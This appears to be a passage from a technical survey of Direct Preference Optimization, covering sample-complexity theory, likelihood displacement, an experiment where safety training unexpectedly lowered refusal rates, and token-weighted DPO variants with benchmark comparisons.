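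Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much data is needed when only the total reward for each attempt is known. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy over $H$ steps can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, and they give an algorithm that matches this apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps can therefore require 16 times as much data for the same error. The hard cases in their proof have only two actions and no randomness in what follows an action, so the extra data is needed because many rewards are compressed into one label. They prove a similar guarantee for pairwise preferences.

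Sometimes the outcome isn't a sum, as when an attempt succeeds only if all $H$ of its steps succeed. Ren and Xie prove that any method that learns from a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts. Intuitively, if someone guesses at random between two options at each of 20 steps, only about one attempt in a million gets every step right, and all the failures look the same.

This makes the theorem in *From r to Q* less reassuring. DPO can represent one error ruining an answer, but learning which error ruined it may take far more data than learning rewards that add up. The worst case is unlikely for a competent model, though. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, 36% of its attempts succeed completely, and most failures contain only one or two errors.

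*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that choose what to try next. It gives an algorithm that needs only a moderate amount of data under suitable coverage conditions, and extends it to preferences between pairs. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more data than step feedback as the number of features in the reward grows, so credit assignment can be hard even in a short response. The positive result carries over poorly to standard DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and can't request new comparisons to clarify which parts mattered.

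### Which assumptions carry over to DPO

Jia and colleagues also prove a version of their result for DPO. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in a pair come from the reference model, that the policy can represent the best solution, and that its log-ratios stay within a fixed range. Under these conditions, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

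Some of these assumptions fit language models reasonably well. A large network can represent a very wide range of policies, and choosing a token has a predictable result, since it only adds that token to the text. Other assumptions fit less well, because annotators like Ana and Ben don't share one reward function, and many datasets, including much of Olmo 3's, pair responses written by models other than the one being trained.

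The assumption about junctions matters most. For a language model, the situation at each token is the entire text so far, so two responses that have diverged never reach the same situation again, even if they later use identical sentences. The theory therefore treats C3 after clear steps and C3 after vague steps as unrelated events, each with its own reward. Because the text forms a tree with no junctions, the argument that exposes hidden errors barely applies.

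Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when DPO works on tokens, the coverage of single steps essentially becomes the coverage of whole responses, and their improvement over earlier results disappears. They see the benefit in areas such as robotics, where different movements can bring a robot to the same position.

Coverage can be much worse for whole responses than for single steps. If a policy makes each token of a 60-token response 10% more likely than the reference model does, the largest ratio for a single step could be 1.1 in a world with junctions, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{60}$, or about 300. The error depends on $\sqrt{\text{coverage} / \text{number of pairs}}$, so keeping the same guarantee would take nearly 300 times as much data. The limit on log-ratios caps this growth, but with a total reward between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it still allows ratios of up to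 about 22,000.

None of this proves that DPO fails on text. The theory allows for the worst case, in which a sentence could be good after one introduction and bad after another for no reason. Real preferences are more regular, and neural networks tend to treat similar passages alike. A model that has learned to avoid a false claim after clear steps will probably also avoid it after vague ones. Similarity between passages can thus partly substitute for the junctions in the theory. Ren and Xie note that theorists can replace the strict coverage condition with one based only on the differences a given class of functions can detect, which would suit this argument better. But someone would still have to show that a particular language model and dataset meet such a condition.

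Using pairs that differ in a single passage, such as the pair that differs only in C3, can also help because the label then indicates which passage mattered. Two independently written responses may diverge within a few words, and the model then has to infer which differences mattered.

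## What training does to good and bad passages

Even when the preference labels don't show which passages mattered, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, whether the passage is good or bad.

### Four passages from the photo answers

| Passage | Response | Direct push | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: clear steps | Chosen | Up | Yes |
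| C3: false claim | Chosen | Up | No |
| R1: correct warning | Rejected | Down | No |
| R3: storage plans | Rejected | Down | Yes |

All four passages depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one also moves the others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, estimate this side effect for whole responses. The same estimate for a single segment $S$ is

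$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(S) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\langle g_S, g_w\rangle - \langle g_S, g_l\rangle\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $m$ is the margin, and $g_S$, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probability of the segment, the chosen response and the rejected response. The inner product $\langle g_S, g_w\rangle$ is large when making the chosen response more likely also makes the segment more likely.

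Suppose the gradient for the clear steps has an inner product of 5 with the gradient for the chosen response and 6 with the gradient for the rejected one, which also explains how to switch on sync. The clear steps then become less likely, even though all 30 of their tokens have a plus sign in the loss.

Making a bad passage less likely doesn't guarantee a better replacement. Training against a rejected token directly raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. If that alternative begins another irrelevant passage, the model may replace one digression with another. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern called squeezing, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already very likely while both responses in the pair become less likely.

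### Words that appear in both responses

Suppose the chosen response is "Deleting a photo also deletes the synced copy" and the rejected one is "Deleting a photo never deletes the synced copy". DPO correctly pushes "also" up and "never" down. The upward and downward pushes cancel exactly on the identical opening, but they cancel only in part on the shared ending, which is a problem.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO made chosen responses less likely when the two responses in each pair differed in only a few tokens, and Yuan and colleagues build on this. Both groups assume that the model gives each shared word at least as high a probability in the chosen response as in the rejected one. Suppose "deletes" has a probability of 0.9 after "also" in the chosen response and 0.7 after "never" in the rejected one. The push on a token's own score has size $1-p$, so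 the chosen response pushes "deletes" up by 0.1 and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.3. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is −0.2, and the word becomes less likely in the correct sentence too.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of tokens before the difference roughly unchanged, makes the differing token in the chosen response more likely, and makes the shared tokens after it less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the chosen response loses. If the model's assumption about probabilities were reversed, the shared ending would become more likely instead.

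They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When the chosen response was "Positive sentiment", it became less likely, and when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", it fell further. This order matches the theory, but by the researchers' own estimate, the responses with shared endings should still have become more likely. They suggest that the estimate, which treats each update as a small straight step, was too loose.

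Ordinary preference pairs can also overlap heavily. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in which the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." The paper also reports that the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses had a positive inner product in 71.4% of the dataset's test pairs. In those pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one to some extent.

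### How other pairs can reverse a wrong push

One bad pair doesn't necessarily decide what the model learns. Suppose 100 pairs each compare an answer that contains the false claim with the same answer without it, and annotators pick the version with the claim 30 times. At the start every pair pushes equally hard, so the 70 downward pushes outweigh the 30 upward ones. As the claim becomes less likely, the 70 pairs push less and the 30 push harder. The two groups balance when the policy assigns a 30% probability to annotators preferring the version with the claim, which gives the claim an implicit reward of −0.85 relative to leaving it out. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of making the claim are then about 5,000 times lower than before training.

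Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a more general version. An update makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

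Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies of a response among the chosen and rejected responses. A response equally common in both has a ratio of 1, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. By analogy, training would not make the correct warning less likely if it appeared in chosen answers as often as in rejected ones.

These results treat the probability of each whole response as if training could adjust it separately. One theorem implies that a response absent from the data keeps its probability. In real networks, training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, and the responses that gain the most probability from DPO sometimes appear in no pair.

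### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model, and it falls as that gap widens. Both responses can therefore become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this in GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. Normal training uses far fewer than a thousand passes, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen to −280.5 after a hundred.

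In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability shifts to responses as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

The researchers produced both kinds with a very simple training setup. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

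| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Mainly other spellings of "yes" |

To score possible next tokens, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token as another list. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

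Suppose each list has two numbers, one for negative meaning and one for how ordinary the word is as a reply. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (2, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), because the negative meaning they share cancels out. A small step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions +2, −2 and +4. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average. If the three tokens start at probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, that average is 2.1, so "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" more likely.

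Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability should rise when each response has one token, which seems to contradict this. But their proof keeps the hidden embeddings fixed and trains only the list of numbers for each token. Razin and colleagues let both change, which is closer to real training.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

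$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts that the chosen one will then lose more probability.

They tested the prediction by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and training three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a subset, the more training reduced the probability of its chosen responses. In the lowest-scoring subsets, training made the chosen responses more likely.

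Razin and colleagues also ranked the pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. That ranking didn't predict displacement, and in most subsets the chosen responses became more likely. Overlap in wording is therefore a poor guide to displacement in ordinary pairs. Pal and colleagues' observation about pairs that differ in a few tokens could still be right, because a general dataset may contain too few such pairs to test it.

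### Training towards refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an attempt to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. The researchers had each model write two responses to every unsafe request in SORRY-Bench. They always ranked a refusal above a response that complied, and when both responses refused or both complied, the ranking model PairRM picked the winner.

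After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. Nothing in this data rewarded helpfulness over refusing, whereas some safety training does trade refusals for helpfulness.

The models already refused most unsafe requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Much of DPO's training therefore lowered the probability of good refusals because another refusal was narrowly preferred. This is the same mistake as lowering the probability of the correct warning in the photo example, but here it affects almost the entire rejected response. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the choice of winner hardly mattered.

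Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. This filter mostly kept pairs in which one response refused and the other complied, so the labels carried information about refusing. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

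### Whether some decline is normal

*From r to Q* offers a less alarming explanation. Rafailov and colleagues start from an identity about the average implicit reward of responses written by the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5 and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. Their average is −0.51, even though one response has become much more likely.

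Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO. Those responses are then typical of what the reference model writes, so their average log-ratio should fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell when they fine-tuned the model first. Without that step, the rewards showed no clear trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

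This probably explains part of the decline in ordinary DPO runs, but it can't explain all of it. Fine-tuning rarely makes a model reproduce the distribution of chosen responses exactly, so the chosen responses could still gain probability while others lose it. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models trained without this fine-tuning. And the identity doesn't show where the probability goes, which determines whether the model shifts toward a harmless paraphrase or toward answering an unsafe request.

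### How much to blame on equal weights

The single-token experiments rule out equal weighting as a necessary cause, because the preferred answer's probability can still collapse when each response has only one token. The identity in *From r to Q* doesn't depend on token weights either. Other recent papers also focus on factors besides token weights. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses it by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

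Equal weights can still make the problem worse in longer responses. The best evidence comes from a different training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards the correct ones relative to the rest. Like DPO, it applies the same penalty to every token of a wrong answer. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single update changed the probability of correct answers to mathematics problems. Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the probability of many of these correct answers rose several times as much.

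Gains were smallest on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. These answers contain the most good text, and an equal penalty applies to it as much as to the errors. But removing the penalties altogether reduced average performance by 1.3%, so the model was also learning something useful from them.

Some of the damage depends more on the total size of the penalty than on how it is divided between tokens. Yang and colleagues multiplied the whole rejected term in the DPO loss by a number below 1, treating good and bad tokens alike. This made the chosen responses more likely than under standard DPO but reduced the margin. Similarly, Dutulescu and colleagues found that a uniformly smaller penalty restored much of DPO's stability at a very low $\beta$, although penalizing good tokens less than bad ones helped further.

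A longer rejected response also tends to have a higher CHES score, because almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings that Razin and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B were positive. This part of the problem comes from summing over tokens without dividing by their number.

Nobody has measured how much of the displacement in DPO comes from equal weights. The evidence suggests that equal weights make displacement worse when a long rejected response contains much of the same good material as the chosen one. The more basic cause is that the loss controls only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, and changing one also changes the other.

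### Which mistake does more harm

If developers could fix only one side of each pair, they would need to know whether encouraging bad passages does more damage than discouraging good ones. Pan and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. The table shows three of the results for UltraFeedback prompts.

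| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Training with much better rejected responses, which presumably contained more good passages, lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2's general questions by 2.9 points, while training with much worse chosen responses lowered it by 10.7. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions: the score fell by 3.5 points with the better rejected responses and 6.1 with the worse chosen ones. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, the two changes lowered the score by about the same amount.

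Each change also narrowed the gap in quality between the two responses, which could have weakened the training signal. The researchers therefore tested the effects of the gap and of the chosen responses' quality separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4.

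Penalising good text can do little harm when the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model during training. The gradient of log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The penalties on the rejected responses therefore nearly cancel, and for small $\beta$ DPO becomes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues compared the two on UltraFeedback, and DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8 for fine-tuning. This cancellation doesn't apply to the chosen responses, so the model still learns to imitate any false claims in them.

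Pan and colleagues scored whole responses, so a better chosen response may have helped because it had more good passages, fewer bad ones, or both. Their results still suggest that, for open-ended questions, the false claim in the chosen photo answer is the more serious mistake. The balance differs for mathematics, where successful solutions rarely contain harmful steps, and for the refusals, where most chosen responses were already fine.

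## What experiments with unequal weights show

If equal weights do harm, better weights should help. Researchers have tried weights from AI judges, from a model's own attention and from several kinds of gradient calculation. The results test this claim only indirectly, because most of these methods also change something else in training.

### The weighted loss

With a weight for every token, the loss on a preference pair becomes

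$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} w_t\, a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} v_t\, a_t^l\right]\right)$$

where $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the token log-ratios in the chosen and rejected responses, as before, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are their weights. If every weight is 1, this is DPO. The weights carry over to the gradient, so at any given step a weight of 2 doubles the push on a token and a weight of 0 removes it.

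In the photo example, giving both the false claim (C3) and the correct warning (R1) a weight of 0 lowers the margin from 0.24 to 0.19, using the same log-ratios as before. Training then stops raising the probability of the false claim and lowering that of the warning, except through side effects of updates to other passages.

Training on this pair would make the false claim less likely only if the claim had a negative weight. Most of the methods below don't allow negative weights, so they can at best ignore a bad passage in a chosen response and must rely on other pairs to discourage it.

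Unequal weights make DPO's original derivation inexact, but the token-by-token derivation in *From r to Q* leaves more room. Suppose the penalty for leaving the reference model has strength $\beta w_t$ at position $t$, and $w_t$ depends only on the prompt and the text so far. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta w_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

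and the values cancel along the response just as they did with a single $\beta$. The weighted loss is therefore exact too, as long as all the tokens that could come next at a given point share one weight.

That condition rules out what critics of DPO would most like to do. After "Deleting from the phone", a method could give the next word extra weight, but the weight would have to be the same whether that word was "never" or "also". The weights in the methods below depend on the token itself or on later text, so none of them quite meets the condition. Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge this for their own weights, which can differ between the chosen and rejected responses even where the preceding text is identical.

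### Weights from a judge, from attention and from implicit rewards

The most direct way to find out which parts of a response are good is to have a judge score them. In 2D-DPO, Li and colleagues have GPT-4o give each sentence five quality scores, then multiply the log-ratio of every token in the sentence by a weighted average of those scores.

The method also selects which sentences to train on. If the chosen response has four sentences and the rejected one has six, it keeps all four from the chosen response and the four lowest-scoring ones from the rejected response. It then pairs each chosen sentence with a rejected one and gives each pair its own term in the loss. A valid warning in a long rejected response can therefore drop out of training.

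AttentionPO gets its token weights from the model itself, without an outside judge. Before training, Huang and colleagues show the model both responses and ask which is better. The model answers with a single letter, and they record its attention, which measures how much it draws on each earlier token to produce that letter. They average the attention over both orders of the two responses and rescale it so that the token weights in each response average 1. The first token of a response receives 8 to 13% of the total attention, far more than its content warrants, so they reset its weight to the average.

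As evidence that the weights make sense, Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the largest average share of attention. Many are judgments, such as "True", "No" and "Negative". But such words often make up most of a very short answer, where every token has a large share. In a five-token answer, the average share is 20%, higher than nearly every figure in the list. The loss multiplies each share by the length of the response, so these words may have had ordinary weights in training.

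Se-DPO takes its weights from DPO's own implicit rewards. Zhao and colleagues treat each token's implicit reward as a noisy reading of a true reward. They then ask which weights make the margin least noisy for a given amount of signal. If the noise in different tokens is independent, the answer is

$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise. Of two tokens with equal rewards, one with four times the variance should get a quarter of the weight.

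Neither the true reward nor the noise can be observed. The method replaces the true reward with the size of the implicit reward, and the noise with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. A small neural network learns to turn these two numbers into a weight during DPO training. All weights stay at 1 for roughly the first 4% of training, because the implicit rewards are still close to 0.

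This derivation assumes that tokens with large implicit rewards are important. Training adjusts both the small network and the policy to lower the same loss, so the network can help by shifting weight to tokens that already separate the two responses, whether or not annotators cared about them.

All three studies used benchmarks with AI judges. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard each compare a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. The table gives DPO's result first and the weighted method's second. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for answer length.

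| Method | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-DPO | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 29.1 → 31.5 | 29.4 → 30.3 | 7.28 → 7.43 |
| 2D-DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.7 → 32.1 | 25.9 → 27.0 | 7.20 → 7.44 |
| AttentionPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on example chats | 22.9 → 21.6 | 38.5 → 49.7 | 6.54 → 6.52 |
| AttentionPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 49.0 → 60.8 | 54.0 → 52.1 | 6.73 → 7.19 |
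| Se-DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.2 → 47.4 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |

The judges, training data and settings differ between studies, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

2D-DPO has the clearest link to the complaint about equal weights, but the smallest gains. On Arena-Hard with Qwen2-7B, DPO scored 29.4, a version of 2D-DPO that scored sentences only for helpfulness reached 29.8, and the full method reached 30.3. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence on its own. The full method beat DPO in all six comparisons in the table, which suggests a small but real improvement. Some of that improvement may come from selecting and matching sentences rather than from weighting them.

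AttentionPO has larger gains, but on a different benchmark for each model. With the model fine-tuned on example chats, it gained 11 points on Arena-Hard and lost 1 on AlpacaEval. With the Instruct model, it gained almost 12 points on AlpacaEval and lost 2 on Arena-Hard. SimPO, which gives all the tokens in a response the same coefficient, reached 32.3 on AlpacaEval with the fine-tuned chat model, far ahead of DPO and AttentionPO. A change to DPO can evidently produce gains of this size without treating tokens differently.

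Huang and colleagues also tried other weights on the Instruct model. Combining attention from all the model's layers gave 54.8 on AlpacaEval. In another version, the model divided each response into parts and rated their importance from 1 to 5. This gave 58.0 on AlpacaEval and 61.4 on Arena-Hard, the best result there. Because the model often failed to reproduce the text it was rating, that version trained on about 10,000 pairs for up to five passes, instead of 60,000 pairs for one pass.

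Every set of weights produced a model that scored above DPO's 49.0 on AlpacaEval. Perhaps all the sets emphasized roughly the right tokens, or perhaps some of the gain came from other settings. The DPO model used settings that Meng and colleagues had tuned for it, while AttentionPO used its own. Training with random weights under AttentionPO's settings would help separate these explanations.

Se-DPO raised scores on two benchmarks by a wide margin but lowered the score on the third, MT-Bench. Its answers on AlpacaEval were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but the length-adjusted win rate rose by 9 points, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the MT-Bench score fell again, from 8.0 to 7.4. In that run the trained model scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. Zhao and colleagues attribute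 the low average to these three subjects, but without DPO's scores by subject it isn't clear how much the weights contributed.

The pattern is still a reason for caution, because a judge can rate a wrong answer highly. It isn't universal, though, since Se-DPO raised the MT-Bench score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 7.9 to 8.3.

Zhao and colleagues also computed weights once, at the end of the equal-weight phase, and froze them. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate only from 40.8% to 41.2%, compared with 50.6% for weights that kept changing. They conclude that the weights must be updated as the model changes. But the frozen weights were computed when the implicit rewards had barely formed, so fixed weights from a better source might do well.

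### Whether a large weight tightens or loosens the tie to the reference model

In Huang and colleagues' method, a large weight keeps the policy closer to the reference model at that token. Zhao and colleagues also start from a penalty that varies by token, but a large weight in their method lets the policy move further from the reference model.

The derivation gives position $t$ a weight of $\beta_t/\beta$, where $\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty at that position and $\beta$ is the common factor in front of the loss. If the rewards of two candidate tokens at that position, counting everything they lead to, differ by 0.2, their log-ratios under the best policy differ by $0.2/\beta_t$, because that policy multiplies each token's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\beta_t}$. Multiplying by $\beta_t$ recovers the difference in reward. Since the loss already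 multiplies by $\beta$, the weight must be $\beta_t/\beta$.

Zhao and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by $\beta_t$ in their formula for the reward, but their loss uses the inverse weight, $\beta/\beta_t$. The two choices compare as follows when $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\beta_t$ | Difference in log-ratio | Weight $\beta_t/\beta$ | Reward difference recovered | Weight $\beta/\beta_t$ | Reward difference recovered |
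|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Only $\beta_t/\beta$ gives the correct 0.2 in every row. A large weight therefore goes with a strong penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model, as Huang and colleagues say. Zhao and colleagues call their loss an approximation because some normalising terms don't cancel once the two responses diverge, but that wouldn't invert the weights.

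The looser reading may still describe part of what happens during training. A token with a weight of 2 is pushed twice as hard at first, so it moves away from the reference model faster. It also needs only half the log-ratio to account for the same reward, so it should eventually stop moving sooner. Both models trained for one pass through the data, so many tokens may never have reached the point where the second effect takes over. In Se-DPO the weights also keep changing, so there is no fixed stopping point.

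This means the researchers' account of a looser penalty can't explain Se-DPO's benchmark results. It doesn't invalidate the results themselves, which depend on the loss the researchers actually used.

### Sparing good text in rejected responses

GAW-PO, the method from Dutulescu and colleagues, changes only the rejected response. For each rejected token, they compute the gradient that would make the token more likely. They compare it with the gradient for the chosen response and with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. If the rejected token's gradient points the same way as either of these, penalising the token would work against something the training is meant to encourage, so the token gets a smaller weight:

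$$v_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the larger of the two inner products. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the best passage in a rejected response keeps about a quarter of its usual penalty, and even the worst loses about a quarter.

The weights in the examples look much like what critics of equal weighting want. One prompt asked for a list in a set format "and no other text", and the rejected response wrapped the list in code-formatting marks. The opening mark got a high weight, while the correctly copied drug names got low ones. In an answer about chemical oxides, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. However, there are only three examples.

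If both responses begin with "Yes, you can", those words cancel out in DPO. In GAW-PO, the chosen copy would have a weight of 1 and the rejected copy a weight of about 0.5, so training would have the side effect of making those words more likely. GAW-PO also roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses, and a smaller penalty might help regardless of how it is divided among the words.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested this with two controls at $\beta = 0.002$, far below the usual 0.1. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of their method's weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. They scored the models automatically on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and factual knowledge.

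| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| Equal, all 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Standard DPO lost almost all its performance at this $\beta$. Most of the recovery therefore came from penalising rejected responses less, without distinguishing good tokens from bad ones. Choosing the tokens well added another 2.1 points. Random weights did worse than equal ones, so unequal weights don't help by themselves and can reduce performance when applied to the wrong tokens.

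This is the best evidence that the division of the penalty matters, because the total was about the same in all three runs. But it depends heavily on one benchmark, HumanEval+, which accounts for more than half of the 2.1-point gap. Without it, the gap shrinks to 1.0.

The HumanEval+ score also changed sharply after a minor change in the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single average gradient with two, one for each group of chosen responses, the score fell from 75.4 to 63.0. With four groups it returned to 75.6. Repeated runs varied by little more than a point, so ordinary noise doesn't explain these changes. The score may depend on something narrow in how the model writes code, rather than on how well the weights protect good text in general.

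The experiments also varied $\beta$ with the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for both methods. DPO and GAW-PO performed similarly at larger values of $\beta$. As $\beta$ decreased, DPO peaked around 0.02 and then deteriorated sharply, whereas GAW-PO generally kept improving down to 0.002, where it beat DPO's best result. Equal penalties on rejected tokens thus seem to do little damage while the policy stays near the reference model, so a developer who keeps $\beta$ at 0.1 may never notice it. They seem to do much more damage when a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move far away.

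Computing GAW-PO's weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 hours of GPU time, more than the roughly 40 hours needed for a training run, but the weights can be reused across runs.

It also leaves every token in the chosen response at a weight of 1. In the photo example, it might protect the warning in the rejected answer, but it would encourage the false claim as much as DPO does. Pan and colleagues' results suggested that, for open-ended questions, encouraging a flaw in the chosen response does more harm than discouraging a good part of the rejected one.

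### Five methods from one starting point

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own data and settings. Dutulescu and colleagues tested several methods by training the same initial Olmo 3 model on the same pairs with each one, using the method's standard settings rather than the very low $\beta$.

| Method | Source of the token weights | Average of 11 benchmarks |
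|---|---|---|
| DPO | All equal to 1 | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | Gap between the probabilities from two extra models, one trained on the labels and one on reversed labels | 41.34 |
| TI-DPO | How strongly the model's output depends on each token, mixed with a bell curve over positions | 40.91 |
| AAO | Lower weights for tokens that closely match a token in the other response | 40.52 |
| GAW-PO | Conflict between gradients | 41.99 |

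The model scored 39.86 before preference training. TIS-DPO scored 0.32 points higher than DPO, but scores varied enough between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance. TI-DPO and AAO scored slightly lower than DPO.

AAO addresses a real problem, which is that DPO pushes content shared by both responses in opposite directions. But it identifies this content by comparing tokens without their context. Dutulescu and colleagues give the example of a wrong "2" in a rejected calculation. AAO treats it as shared because a "2" appears correctly elsewhere in the chosen response, so it reduces the weight on the token that caused the error.

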